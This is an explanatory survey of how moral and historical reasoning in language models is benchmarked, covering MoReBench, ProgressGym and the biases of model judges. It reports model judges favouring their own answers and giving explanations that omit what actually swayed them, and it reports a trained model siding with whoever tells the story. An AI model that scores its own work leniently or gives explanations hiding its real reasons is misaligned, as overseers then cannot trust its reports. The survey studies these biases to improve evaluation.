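Moral philosophers might be better placed than the public to provide an answer key, because they spend their careers studying arguments like these. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people rate philosophers' answers more highly than the public's. They collected answers to 12 new moral scenarios from philosophers, members of the public and six language models, and chose the best answer from each human group for each scenario. Then 586 people without a philosopher's training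 compared the answers in pairs.

The raters compared how well each answer picked out what mattered morally, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and noticed missing information. The philosophers did not score significantly higher than the public on any of these. They did best at reaching a clear conclusion, where raters would prefer a philosopher's answer about 52% of the time by the Bradley-Terry estimate.

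Given this result, researchers can't assume that an expert's verdict will persuade the people who read the score. The result doesn't prove that philosophers reason no better than anyone else, because the raters may not have recognised better reasoning, and the public's answers were a selection of the best ones. Experts also disagree with each other about many moral questions, so an answer key based on one philosopher's verdicts would partly measure agreement with that philosopher.

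### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In all but one, the researchers asked the models for verdicts. In 52 papers (75%), they compared the models' judgments with a reference they treated as correct, such as crowd workers' votes or experts' opinions. Only 10 papers (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, and 27 (39%) assessed the quality of the reasoning. Almost all the theories behind the tests came from Western philosophy and psychology.

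Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing whether a model is reasonable, because thoughtful people can disagree on most complex moral questions. They describe a reasonable model as one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Two opposite answers could therefore both pass. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and a panel of philosophers in 1925 might have judged the marriage bar clearly acceptable.

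Their other main objection is that the questions largely identify the moral issue for the model. A model asked "Should a board dismiss a teacher because she has married?" doesn't have to work out which fact matters. Only one of the 69 papers gave models something like a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral issue.

Kilov and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that this can make a large difference. They first used scenarios from published tests, then wrote scenarios that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than the public at picking out what mattered to clearly worse. The estimates imply that raters would have preferred its answer about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public on the new scenarios. The size of the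 drop is uncertain because the two experiments used different scenarios and people. The models are also old now.

A less direct question could be very informative when testing a historical model. A historian could give it the minutes of a school board meeting that mention a leaking roof, a coal contract and the resignation of a teacher who has married, and ask whether anything in them deserves discussion. If the model mentions only the roof and the coal, it may be faithfully reflecting what many people in 1925 overlooked. That answer would meet the period standard but fail a moral test of whether the model raises the resignation unprompted. A direct question about the teacher would not reveal this omission, because it would already bring up the subject.

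### MoReBench

The largest attempt to score moral reasoning with rubrics is *MoReBench* (2025). It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 yes-or-no criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each scenario has 20 to 49 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. In about 59% of the scenarios, the model advises a person, and in the rest it must decide for itself what to do.

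The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other, is clear, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice. Experts weighted each criterion from 1 to 3, or from −1 to −3 if it described a fault. They were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever side the answers took.

In one scenario, Alex, the strongest climber on a research expedition in the Himalayas, is showing early signs of altitude sickness, but turning back would mean losing data that might lead to medical treatments. The rubric gives 3 points each for recognising that other climbers may also be in danger, explaining that turning back could lead to deaths by delaying treatments, and reaching a clear conclusion. It deducts 3 points each for claiming that one choice is always correct and for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with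 a colleague.

The rubric doesn't reward turning back or penalise going on, so a well-argued reply that tells the team to keep climbing with a confused and possibly deteriorating climber could get full marks. The test is meant to allow different conclusions, but some people would think such a reply had got the most important thing wrong. MoReBench does let a rubric require a particular answer when all reasonable arguments lead to it. Reviewers also had to remove criteria that assumed claims many moral philosophers reject. Both rules depend on what philosophers think now.

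#### How it turns criteria into a score

The researchers describe a scale on which an answer gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and commits no faults, and 0 if it does the reverse. That corresponds to:

**score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)**

The paper's printed equation ranges from −1 to 1 and, read literally, adds points for committing faults, so it probably contains a notation error. The rule the paper describes in words also differs from the HealthBench rule because it gives credit for avoiding faults. In the Himalayan rubric, the positive weights total 45 and the two faults total 6. A blank answer avoids both faults, so it would score 6 out of 51, or about 12%, compared with 0 under the HealthBench rule.

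A stricter version, MoReBench-Hard, multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides the result by the average length of its responses in characters, so a model that averages 2,000 characters loses half its score. This discourages padding but could also penalise answers that have to be long to consider both sides.

#### The judge and the experts

To choose a model judge, the researchers had two experts grade three models' responses to 100 scenarios. They compared several model judges with one expert's marks on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. The experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.589 in PRBench, a law and finance test. This is probably because, for many criteria, graders only had to check whether a response mentioned something. Writing a criterion such as "identifies that Alex is the strongest climber" and choosing its weight took moral judgment, but deciding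 whether a response meets it does not.

The researchers calculated macro-F1 separately for each of the three models and each of the two kinds of scenario, and reported the lowest of the five scores. GPT-5 did best with 77.46%, but they chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.29% and cost $1.91 instead of $156.12. These scores aren't directly comparable with the roughly 80% that the best judges reached on PRBench, which was an overall score rather than the lowest of five. A score of 76.29% still leaves considerable room for error on individual criteria, including any from the judge's own moral leanings.

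#### Whether the rubrics favour one side

The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favoured one conclusion. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly chosen side, and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite side. Their arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing the two groups' average scores can miss bias in individual rubrics. If half the rubrics strongly favoured "yes" and half strongly favoured "no", the random choice of sides would spread the advantage over both groups, and the averages would still be about the same. To detect this, the researchers would need to measure the gap between the two arguments' scores within each scenario. In a separate check, the scores did distinguish arguments that experts had written to be poor, middling or good.

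#### What models scored

MoReBench mainly grades the notes that a reasoning model writes before its reply. In the paper's table, the notes from 14 models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The paper's text gives lower averages of 77.5% and 41.5%. The score for avoiding harm is probably high partly because some of its criteria describe faults, and a model can satisfy these by not mentioning the subject.

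Larger models did not reliably score higher. In several model families, the smallest model did best, possibly because larger models write down fewer of their steps. The judge can credit only the steps that appear in the text, and for some commercial models that text is only a summary of the notes. Models' scores for their notes were only weakly related to their scores for their final replies (a correlation of 0.21 without the length adjustment). Anyone reporting a score for moral reasoning therefore has to state which text the judge read.

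In a later summary of the test, also titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) acknowledge that the experts came mostly from Western countries. More than half lived in the United States, and 74% were men. Another group might have listed different considerations or given them different weights, particularly for questions about family and religion.

#### The married teacher again

A short invented rubric in the style of MoReBench shows how this kind of scoring would treat the two answers about the married teacher.

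| Criterion | Weight | Answer defending the marriage bar | Mrs Christie's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the needs of single women looking for work | 2 | Yes | No |
| Considers the effect on teaching | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers the dismissed teacher's own interests | 3 | No | No |
| Asks whether the same rule should apply to married men | 2 | No | No |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 3 | Yes | Yes |
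| **Score** | | **7/12 = 0.58** | **5/12 = 0.42** |

The defence of the marriage bar beats Mrs Christie's answer, although only hers satisfies the 1979 convention. Her answer loses because it is one sentence long and mentions only efficiency. The result is a reasonable measure of how many considerations each answer covers, but it would be a badly misleading measure of which answer is morally better. A historian who wants to know both should report the verdict and the reasoning separately.

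MoReBench-Theory, a smaller companion test with 150 scenarios, specifies in advance which of five ethical theories a model should reason from. Models averaged 65.9% when reasoning from duties in the manner of Kant and 64.8% when following Bentham's rule of producing the most happiness. They did worse with Aristotle's ethics of character (58.0%) and with Gauthier's theory that morality rests on mutually beneficial agreement (56.7%). An answer counts as correct if it follows the theory, whether or not the theory is true. The same approach would suit a historical test, with a rubric based on how followers of a particular religious or political tradition in 1925 would have reasoned about the teacher.

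### Arguing well without judging well

Scoring the reasoning might be enough if good reasoning led to good verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether it does by training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better. They took 156 dilemmas from four 19th-century novels and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred.

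The model's preferences between arguments were fairly reasonable. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it preferred the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time, and in those cases it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time. The researchers then tested the trained model on moral questions it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
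|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's way of framing the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive and consistent, but its judgment did not improve. In nearly half the disputes, it still sided with whichever party told the story. Its arguments contained more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict tends to build on whatever premise the user supplies.

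They tested only one small model and trained each version once. The fable test accepts just one moral per fable, and the models themselves scored the hedging and framing. But the change in consistency and the fall in fable accuracy don't depend on a model judge, and both also appeared in two variations of the training.

The finding is a problem for any test that treats consistency as evidence of moral competence. Treating similar cases alike is one of the four things Snoswell and colleagues look for, and a model can improve at it without improving at the others. The finding is also a reason to be careful with general criteria such as "argues convincingly", because a historical model that writes "A board does right to ask for a lady teacher's resignation" may sound more convincing than one that admits doubt. Criteria about specific considerations, like those in MoReBench, give less weight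 to tone.

### Moral change as the answer key

Some researchers avoid choosing a norm by using the historical record of moral change as the reference. In an early example, ProgressGym (2024), Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century. They made 18 models, a smaller and a larger one for each century, by further training Llama 3 on that century's text. Because Llama 3 is a modern model, the resulting models aren't strictly historical and may retain modern knowledge and attitudes.

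Qiu and colleagues asked the models thousands of questions about moral rules, values and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as a list of 19 numbers. They measured how similar two lists were with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions. What counts as a correct answer depends on the task:

- In **PG-Follow**, a system should match the values of the model for the same century. This resembles the period standard, with a model standing in for the people of the time.
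- In **PG-Predict**, a system should match the values of later centuries, and the scoring favours matches with the more distant future.
- In **PG-Coevolve**, the system also influences the model that represents people, and the score depends on how close that model comes to the values of later centuries.

PG-Predict gives a higher score when a system's best match is with a later century. For each century, the scorer takes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. Suppose there are only three centuries, and the similarities in chronological order are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The highest is 0.9 each time, so the total is 2.7. If the order were reversed, the total would be 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0.

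Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it makes no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, but PG-Predict treats whatever came later as progress. This can easily be wrong over short periods. In 1932 both the US federal government and New South Wales adopted measures against working wives. If opinion moved the same way, a similar test covering 1925 to 1932 would have rewarded a model for turning against married women working as teachers. ProgressGym uses steps of a century, which would hide such a reversal.

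Nearly all the texts are in English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they describe their comparison of training methods as exploratory. A high score on PG-Follow means that a system resembles a modified modern model, which may not resemble the people of the century it is meant to represent.

Ghenis uses real survey answers, not models, as the standard for scoring. The study covers 16 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects including abortion, the death penalty and whether women are suited to politics. For each question, Ghenis calculated the percentage of people who gave the answer he classed as liberal. He then gave a language model the percentages for earlier years and had it predict a later one. The error is the difference, in percentage points, between the prediction and the survey's result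 for that year.

Ghenis tested GPT-4o on survey years after its training data ended in October 2023, so that it could not simply recall the results. GPT-4o had to predict the share of Americans who would say in 2024 that same-sex relations were not wrong. That share had long been rising and reached 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the survey found 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have been wrong by 7 points instead of 14. Some of the fall may be due to a change in the survey from in-person interviews to questionnaires that people mostly completed online.

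This standard is much clearer than the others because anyone can check a percentage. It also requires good surveys, and regular opinion polling in the United States began only in the 1930s. But it scores predictions about what people will believe, which doesn't settle whether those beliefs are right. A model that predicted 55% would have been right about American opinion in 2024, but its accuracy would not have shown that same-sex relations had become more wrong since 2021.

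## Which biases of the judge distort these scores?

A model judge usually scores the answers, whichever standard the rubric applies. Its random mistakes tend to cancel out over several hundred answers, but a bias pushes the scores in the same direction every time, so grading more answers doesn't remove it.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described three biases in 2023, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Judges favoured answers that appeared in a certain position, were longer, or were written by the judge itself. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists many more, including deference to authoritative references and to majority opinion. Newer judges have largely lost some of these biases but not others. Researchers have done much less to test the biases that matter most for historical and moral answers, such as hindsight.

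### Length, position and layout

A judge may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. This bias could come from its training, because the reward models that score a chatbot's answers at that stage also favour longer ones, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much length now affects judges' choices. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. Its score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The two studies have five judges in common.

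| Judge | Length, padded pairs (Soumik) | Length, ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Position (Norman and colleagues) | Layout (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | 0.057 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | 0.002 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | 0.125 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | 0.045 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | 0.008 | +0.68 |

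Three of the five judges strongly preferred longer answers in the padded pairs, even though the ordinary pairs suggest that length bias has disappeared. Ordinary answers also differ in quality, which probably hides the effect of length, so a low correlation with length on those answers is not enough to show that a judge is unbiased. The judges could still recognise real gaps, and all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time when Soumik cut answers short. Lin found no length bias in the Taiwanese exam study, so a detailed rubric may offer some protection.

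The position score measures how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50% when it sees every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so it chose one of the two positions 62.5% of the time. Qwen 3 8B had the worst score of the 21 judges, 0.192. Both gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran them again, but this doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also give the same verdicts every time.

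Soumik found hardly any position bias in the same Gemini model, but each test pair contained two identical answers, which makes a tie easy to spot. A better test would use different answers of similar quality. Position bias can distort rankings built from comparisons, such as Chronologic's, so Underwood and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. It can't affect a judge that marks one answer at a time.

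The last column of the table measures the preference for answers with headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose with the same content. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This bias could put a historical model at a serious disadvantage, because books and newspapers from before 1931 are rarely formatted like a chatbot's reply. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by removing the formatting from every answer before grading.

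### Leniency and self-preference

A lenient judge passes answers that don't meet a criterion. The two small judges in Tiwari's study were too lenient, while the judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every judge's scores.

Leniency also makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that meet a criterion and 20% of those that don't. A model that meets the criterion 40% of the time will score 50%, and one that meets it 60% of the time will score 65%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. To detect leniency, a researcher can write answers that clearly fail each criterion and count how many the judge passes.

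If a judge passes its own bad answers, it may simply be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated the two effects. They took the criteria that an answer had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate for its own answers by its average error rate for unrelated models' answers:

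**self-preference ratio = error rate on own failed criteria ÷ average error rate on unrelated models' failed criteria**

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failing answers and 10% of other models' failing answers, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is.

The first test used criteria that a program could check, such as an instruction to write without commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, although only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming tasks, most judges clearly favoured their own code, so even a perfectly objective criterion does not guarantee an unbiased score.

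For the medical answers in HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues couldn't be certain which judgments were right, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five large judges. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Two Llama judges judged their own answers more harshly than other models'. In a separate test, majority voting reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

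Self-preference was stronger for negative criteria, which describe faults. This is a problem for historical rubrics, where anachronism is otherwise safest to score as a negative criterion. If a judge has to grade answers from its own model family, a person should check its anachronism scores first.

Model judges seem to favour their own answers partly because they can recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found that judges better at identifying their own answers also tended to favour them more. They also found that the bias was worst when a judge compared two answers side by side, which fits this explanation because its own answer is easier to pick out that way.

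### A judge that helped to train the model

A judge can also favour a model that it helped to train. The training of the language model talkie shows how this could happen. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies to invented prompts, then trained talkie to produce more of the kinds of reply that Claude rated higher. On prompts not used in training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used selected conversations between talkie and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

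The rise in the rating is partly circular, because the same judge set the target and measured progress towards it. Keeping some prompts out of the training shows that talkie had not just memorised good replies. But we can't tell from this rating whether it became better at following instructions or only at writing what Claude rates highly. After the training, a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, which people rarely did in conversation in 1930.

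Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. They hope to eventually use historical models as judges, which would remove the influence of modern taste. But a judge trained on the same old books as the model it grades could still give familiar text higher scores.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this kind of favouritism directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a small "student" model on each "teacher" model's answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. For each pair of students, the researchers calculated how far a student's win rate from its own teacher was above the average of its win rates from both teachers, then divided that difference by the average. If its own teacher gave it a 60% win rate and the other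 teacher gave it 40%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

| How the judge was related to the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of replies for training | 5.2% |
| A different model from the same series wrote the training answers | 8.9% |
| The judge came from an older series of the same family as the model that wrote the training answers | 2.8% |

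These figures are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect, so the effect depends on the models involved. The second row is closest to Claude's main role in talkie's training, which suggests a modest bias. The conversations with Claude Opus may have added to it, but we can't infer the size of talkie's bias from an experiment on other models.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether a text looks familiar is not a safeguard. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, from 17.5% to 9.0% with a newer judge, which suggests the judges were responding to shared stylistic habits.

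This matters for Chronologic because Underwood and colleagues used the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its pass-or-fail questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to compare the writing. A family preference could explain some of talkie's lead of about seven points over GPT-4o in writing. It can't explain why talkie did so much worse than the newest models, since the preference would have raised talkie's scores. Luo and colleagues graded talkie with Gemini, so their results don't have this problem.

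DeShong and colleagues checked for the same bias in their dental coaches, which they had trained on examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. By their criterion, no judge favoured its own family or the source of the training data. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't prove that there was no bias. A direct check for talkie would be to have an unrelated judge rate its replies from before and after training. If that judge's ratings rose much less than Claude's did, much of the improvement would be specific to Claude's ratings.

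### Knowing how history turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff first measured it in people in 1975. He called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*. A related error, outcome bias, is to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 medical supervisors gave trainees' decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the versions of each case differed only in their final sentence.

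The outcome should count toward the hindsight score, but a judge is biased if the outcome also affects its period or reasoning score. Talkie's reply that there would be no second world war was a believable view in 1930, but a judge may mark it down as naive because war broke out in 1939. The same judge might give a high reasoning score to a model that predicted war in 1939 on the grounds that nine is an unlucky number, simply because war did break out that year.

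A modern model would have difficulty judging without using its later knowledge. *ExAnte*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, tested whether models could reason as if it were an earlier date, in tasks such as predicting share prices and events. Even with an explicit cutoff, the models often relied on information from after that date. Telling a judge to "grade as if it were 1930" may therefore not be enough.

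Other researchers have tested models for hindsight bias with psychology tests, as in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025). *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study of how seeing future data affects a model's clinical judgments. None of this work shows how much hindsight changes a judge's marks for historical answers, so hindsight bias in these scores is likely but unmeasured.

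A researcher could measure the effect of knowing the outcome by adapting the experiment with the medical supervisors. The judge's training data covers the Second World War, so the test needs events whose outcomes aren't in that data. For example, a historian could invent a town whose school board predicts in 1925 that dismissing married teachers will leave it short of staff. The judge would grade this prediction twice by the period standard, once with a note that the shortage occurred and once with a note that it didn't. Any consistent difference in the marks would be due to the outcome.

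### Old dates and old wording

Model judges can be biased against answers labelled with an old date. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave two judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer in each pair labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. It then swapped the labels without changing the answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted by 16 points.

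Some of this may be reasonable. A judge scoring for correctness has reason to mark down a factual answer from 1950, at least if it can't check the content. That reason is weaker for short stories, but GPT-4o still shifted by 16 points there, while Gemini shifted by only 4. A rubric that rewards period authenticity might reverse the effect and give old dates undeserved credit. In either case, evaluators should hide from the judge which answers come from a historical model.

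Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned the date, citing clarity or completeness instead. A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), again found that judges favoured answers with recent dates and that their explanations rarely mentioned this. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for bias.

The evidence that judges mistake archaic wording for error is only indirect. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that judges may score expressions from unfamiliar cultures poorly, and past cultures could easily be unfamiliar to them. Luo and colleagues found that older prose made common-sense questions harder for a modern model, but that model was answering questions, not grading answers. A judge could treat "shew" as a misspelling of "show", or mark a factually correct reply as unclear because its sentences are long.

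The opposite mistake is to accept pastiche as authentic, as the small model that Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens used as a judge did with a fine-tuned model's imitations. A large chatbot that exaggerates the strangeness of the past when it writes may also prefer exaggerated writing to authentic writing when it grades. That is also an inference, but a historian could test it by adding a few uses of "thee" and "thou" to a genuine letter from 1925 and checking whether the chatbot gives it a higher mark for style.

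### Agreeing with the judge's morals

A judge may reward an answer for reaching the same moral verdict as its own. There is good evidence that models' moral judgments differ from people's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4. The scenes included a boy laughing at an amputee, which violates care, and a girl taking the car against her father's orders, which violates authority.

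Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than a representative sample of Americans did. Each company's larger models generally differed more from the public than its smaller ones. The invented defence of the marriage bar appeals to a husband's duty and a board's right to decide, so a model may give its reasons less weight than many people would, even today. But the models in this study were giving their own opinions, so the results don't show whether they would also give such an answer lower marks for its reasoning.

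*BiasScope* (2026) describes a tendency of judges to focus on whether the conclusion is correct and overlook faulty reasoning. On a moral question where the rubric names no norm, the judge may treat its own conclusion as the correct one.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, came close to testing this directly. They collected questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas, and had a model write up to 100 words in support of each side. Another copy of the same model then judged the arguments. When it compared the two sides, it called a tie much less often than the model had stayed neutral when answering the questions itself. When the arguments on moral dilemmas were scored separately out of 10, some judges gave the two sides equal marks more often than they had stayed neutral, and others less often.

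This shows that judges favour one side, but not that moral agreement is the reason. The same model wrote both arguments, and it may have written better ones for the side it favoured. Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations and concluded that the judges prioritised reasoning and presentation, but such explanations can leave out what influenced the judges. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old now.

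*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some evidence against moral agreement bias. In its experiment, a model judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the debating models' own prior beliefs. The judge may not have shared those beliefs, so this evidence is weak, and the bias remains plausible but unproven.

Specific criteria should reduce the influence of a judge's own values. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges and found that even when two of them chose different winners, they agreed on the answers' individual qualities 85.9% of the time. In one case the judges split 8 to 11 over which advice on home workouts was better, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific. They detected the same features but weighted them differently. A rubric therefore leaves less room for the judge's values if it scores whether an answer considers the dismissed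 teacher's interests, with a weight fixed in advance, than if it scores whether the reasoning is good.

### Testing a judge with altered answers

Researchers can look for most of these biases before they have human grades. They change one feature of an answer that should not affect the score and see whether the score changes.

| Change | What should happen | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
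| Swap the order of two answers | The same answer wins | Position bias |
| Pad an answer with sentences that add nothing | The marks stay the same | Length bias |
| Modernise the spelling and old-fashioned words | Marks for content stay the same, and marks for period style fall | If content marks rise, the judge was treating old wording as error |
| Keep the reasoning and reverse the verdict | Marks for individual considerations stay the same | Moral agreement bias |
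| Use a judge from another family | The gaps between models stay about the same | Self-preference or a bias from training |

Reversing the verdict takes the most care, because the reasoning has to be able to support either conclusion. An invented example for the married teacher might be:

> There are single women in want of a post, and a wife may look to her husband's wage. Yet this teacher has served the school well, and no board asks a man to resign upon his marriage. On the whole the board does right to dismiss her.

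The second version would end "does wrong to dismiss her". Both versions consider single women, the teacher's record and the different rule for men, so they should get the same marks on those three criteria. A criterion taken from the 1979 UN convention should give different results because it concerns the verdict.

Judges differ in leniency, so the last test compares the gaps between models instead of their raw scores. If talkie leads GPT-4o by seven points with a Claude judge but trails it with both a Gemini judge and a GPT judge, the lead probably comes from the Claude judge. The GPT judge's result would be weak evidence on its own, because that judge might favour GPT-4o.

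Some marks will change when a judge grades the same answer twice, so researchers should also regrade some unaltered answers to see how often that happens. They should then check whether the marks that change after an edit mostly move in one direction. Suppose modernising the spelling of 50 answers makes 12 of them gain a content criterion and three lose it. If the changes were random, with gains and losses equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. If eight had gained it and seven had lost it, the judge would look unreliable but not biased against old spelling.

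Telling a judge to be fair is unlikely to remove a known bias. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4, using pairs of answers that people had already judged. One answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, and GPT-4's mistakes favoured that model more often than the other by 17.8 points. The difference was 18.3 points with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Adjusting its scores afterwards, using a separate set of examples, reduced the difference to 7.3.

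## What can human spot checks show, and how many are needed?

A researcher who distrusts model judges can grade every answer by hand, as one writer on the forum LessWrong did. The writer's premise was that people often have to break a taboo to object to a widely accepted wrong. In America in 1850, for example, it would have been taboo to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. The writer wanted to know whether chatbots could name present-day taboos that might deserve the same questioning.

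The author ran one prompt ten times on each of five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and sorted the answers into genuine taboos, false positives and repeats. As a rule of thumb, an answer counted as a genuine taboo if the author would not feel comfortable tweeting the view. The models named genuine taboos much of the time. GPT-4o seemed to do worst, and models that reason before replying seemed to give fewer false positives.

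Grading by hand avoids a model judge's biases, but the score then depends on one person's sense of what is taboo. The author acknowledged this and added that ten runs per model were too few to rank the models. The rule of thumb that a claim is taboo if the author wouldn't tweet it also has exceptions. For example, the author wouldn't tweet that 1 + 1 = 4, which nobody considers taboo.

The author had printed only examples that seemed unlikely to start a distracting argument, and at first mentioned this only in the comments. One reader objected that this undermined any impression they had formed from the list. The author then added a footnote saying that anyone could run the prompt to see the full range of answers. This didn't answer the objection, because a new run produces new answers and doesn't show how the author scored the old ones. Publishing all the original answers with their marks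 would have solved the problem.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Grading by hand is practical for 50 runs, but a test like LEXRUBRIC, with more than 220,000 judgments, has to rely on a model judge and a human spot check.

If the judge gets a share *p* of its marks wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen marks are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a simple rule for a sample with no errors, at 95% confidence:

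**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If 50 spot checks find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would be 600 mistakes in a test with 10,000 marks. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no mistakes.

The rule no longer applies once the checker finds an error. Five errors in 50 checks suggest an error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The rule also assumes that the checker catches every error. If a historian misses half of the judge's mistakes, finding none in 50 marks still doesn't rule out an error rate of 12%.

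### Which answers to check

A simple random sample can miss a serious problem in a small part of the test. Suppose a test has 900 answers about dated events and 100 about what people considered right, and the judge mismarks 2% of the first group and 30% of the second. A random sample of 50 would include only about five of the moral answers, and there is a 17% chance that the judge marked all five correctly.

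Checking 25 answers from each group is better, because it would reveal about seven or eight errors among the moral ones. To estimate the overall error rate, the researcher must then weight each group by its share of all the answers. This gives 4.8% here, while a plain average of the two groups' error rates would give 16%.

The sample should also cover every model in the test, because the judge may make more errors on one model's style than another's. It should include enough answers at each score level. If the judge flags an anachronism in only 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 will contain about two or three flagged answers, too few to tell whether those verdicts are sound.

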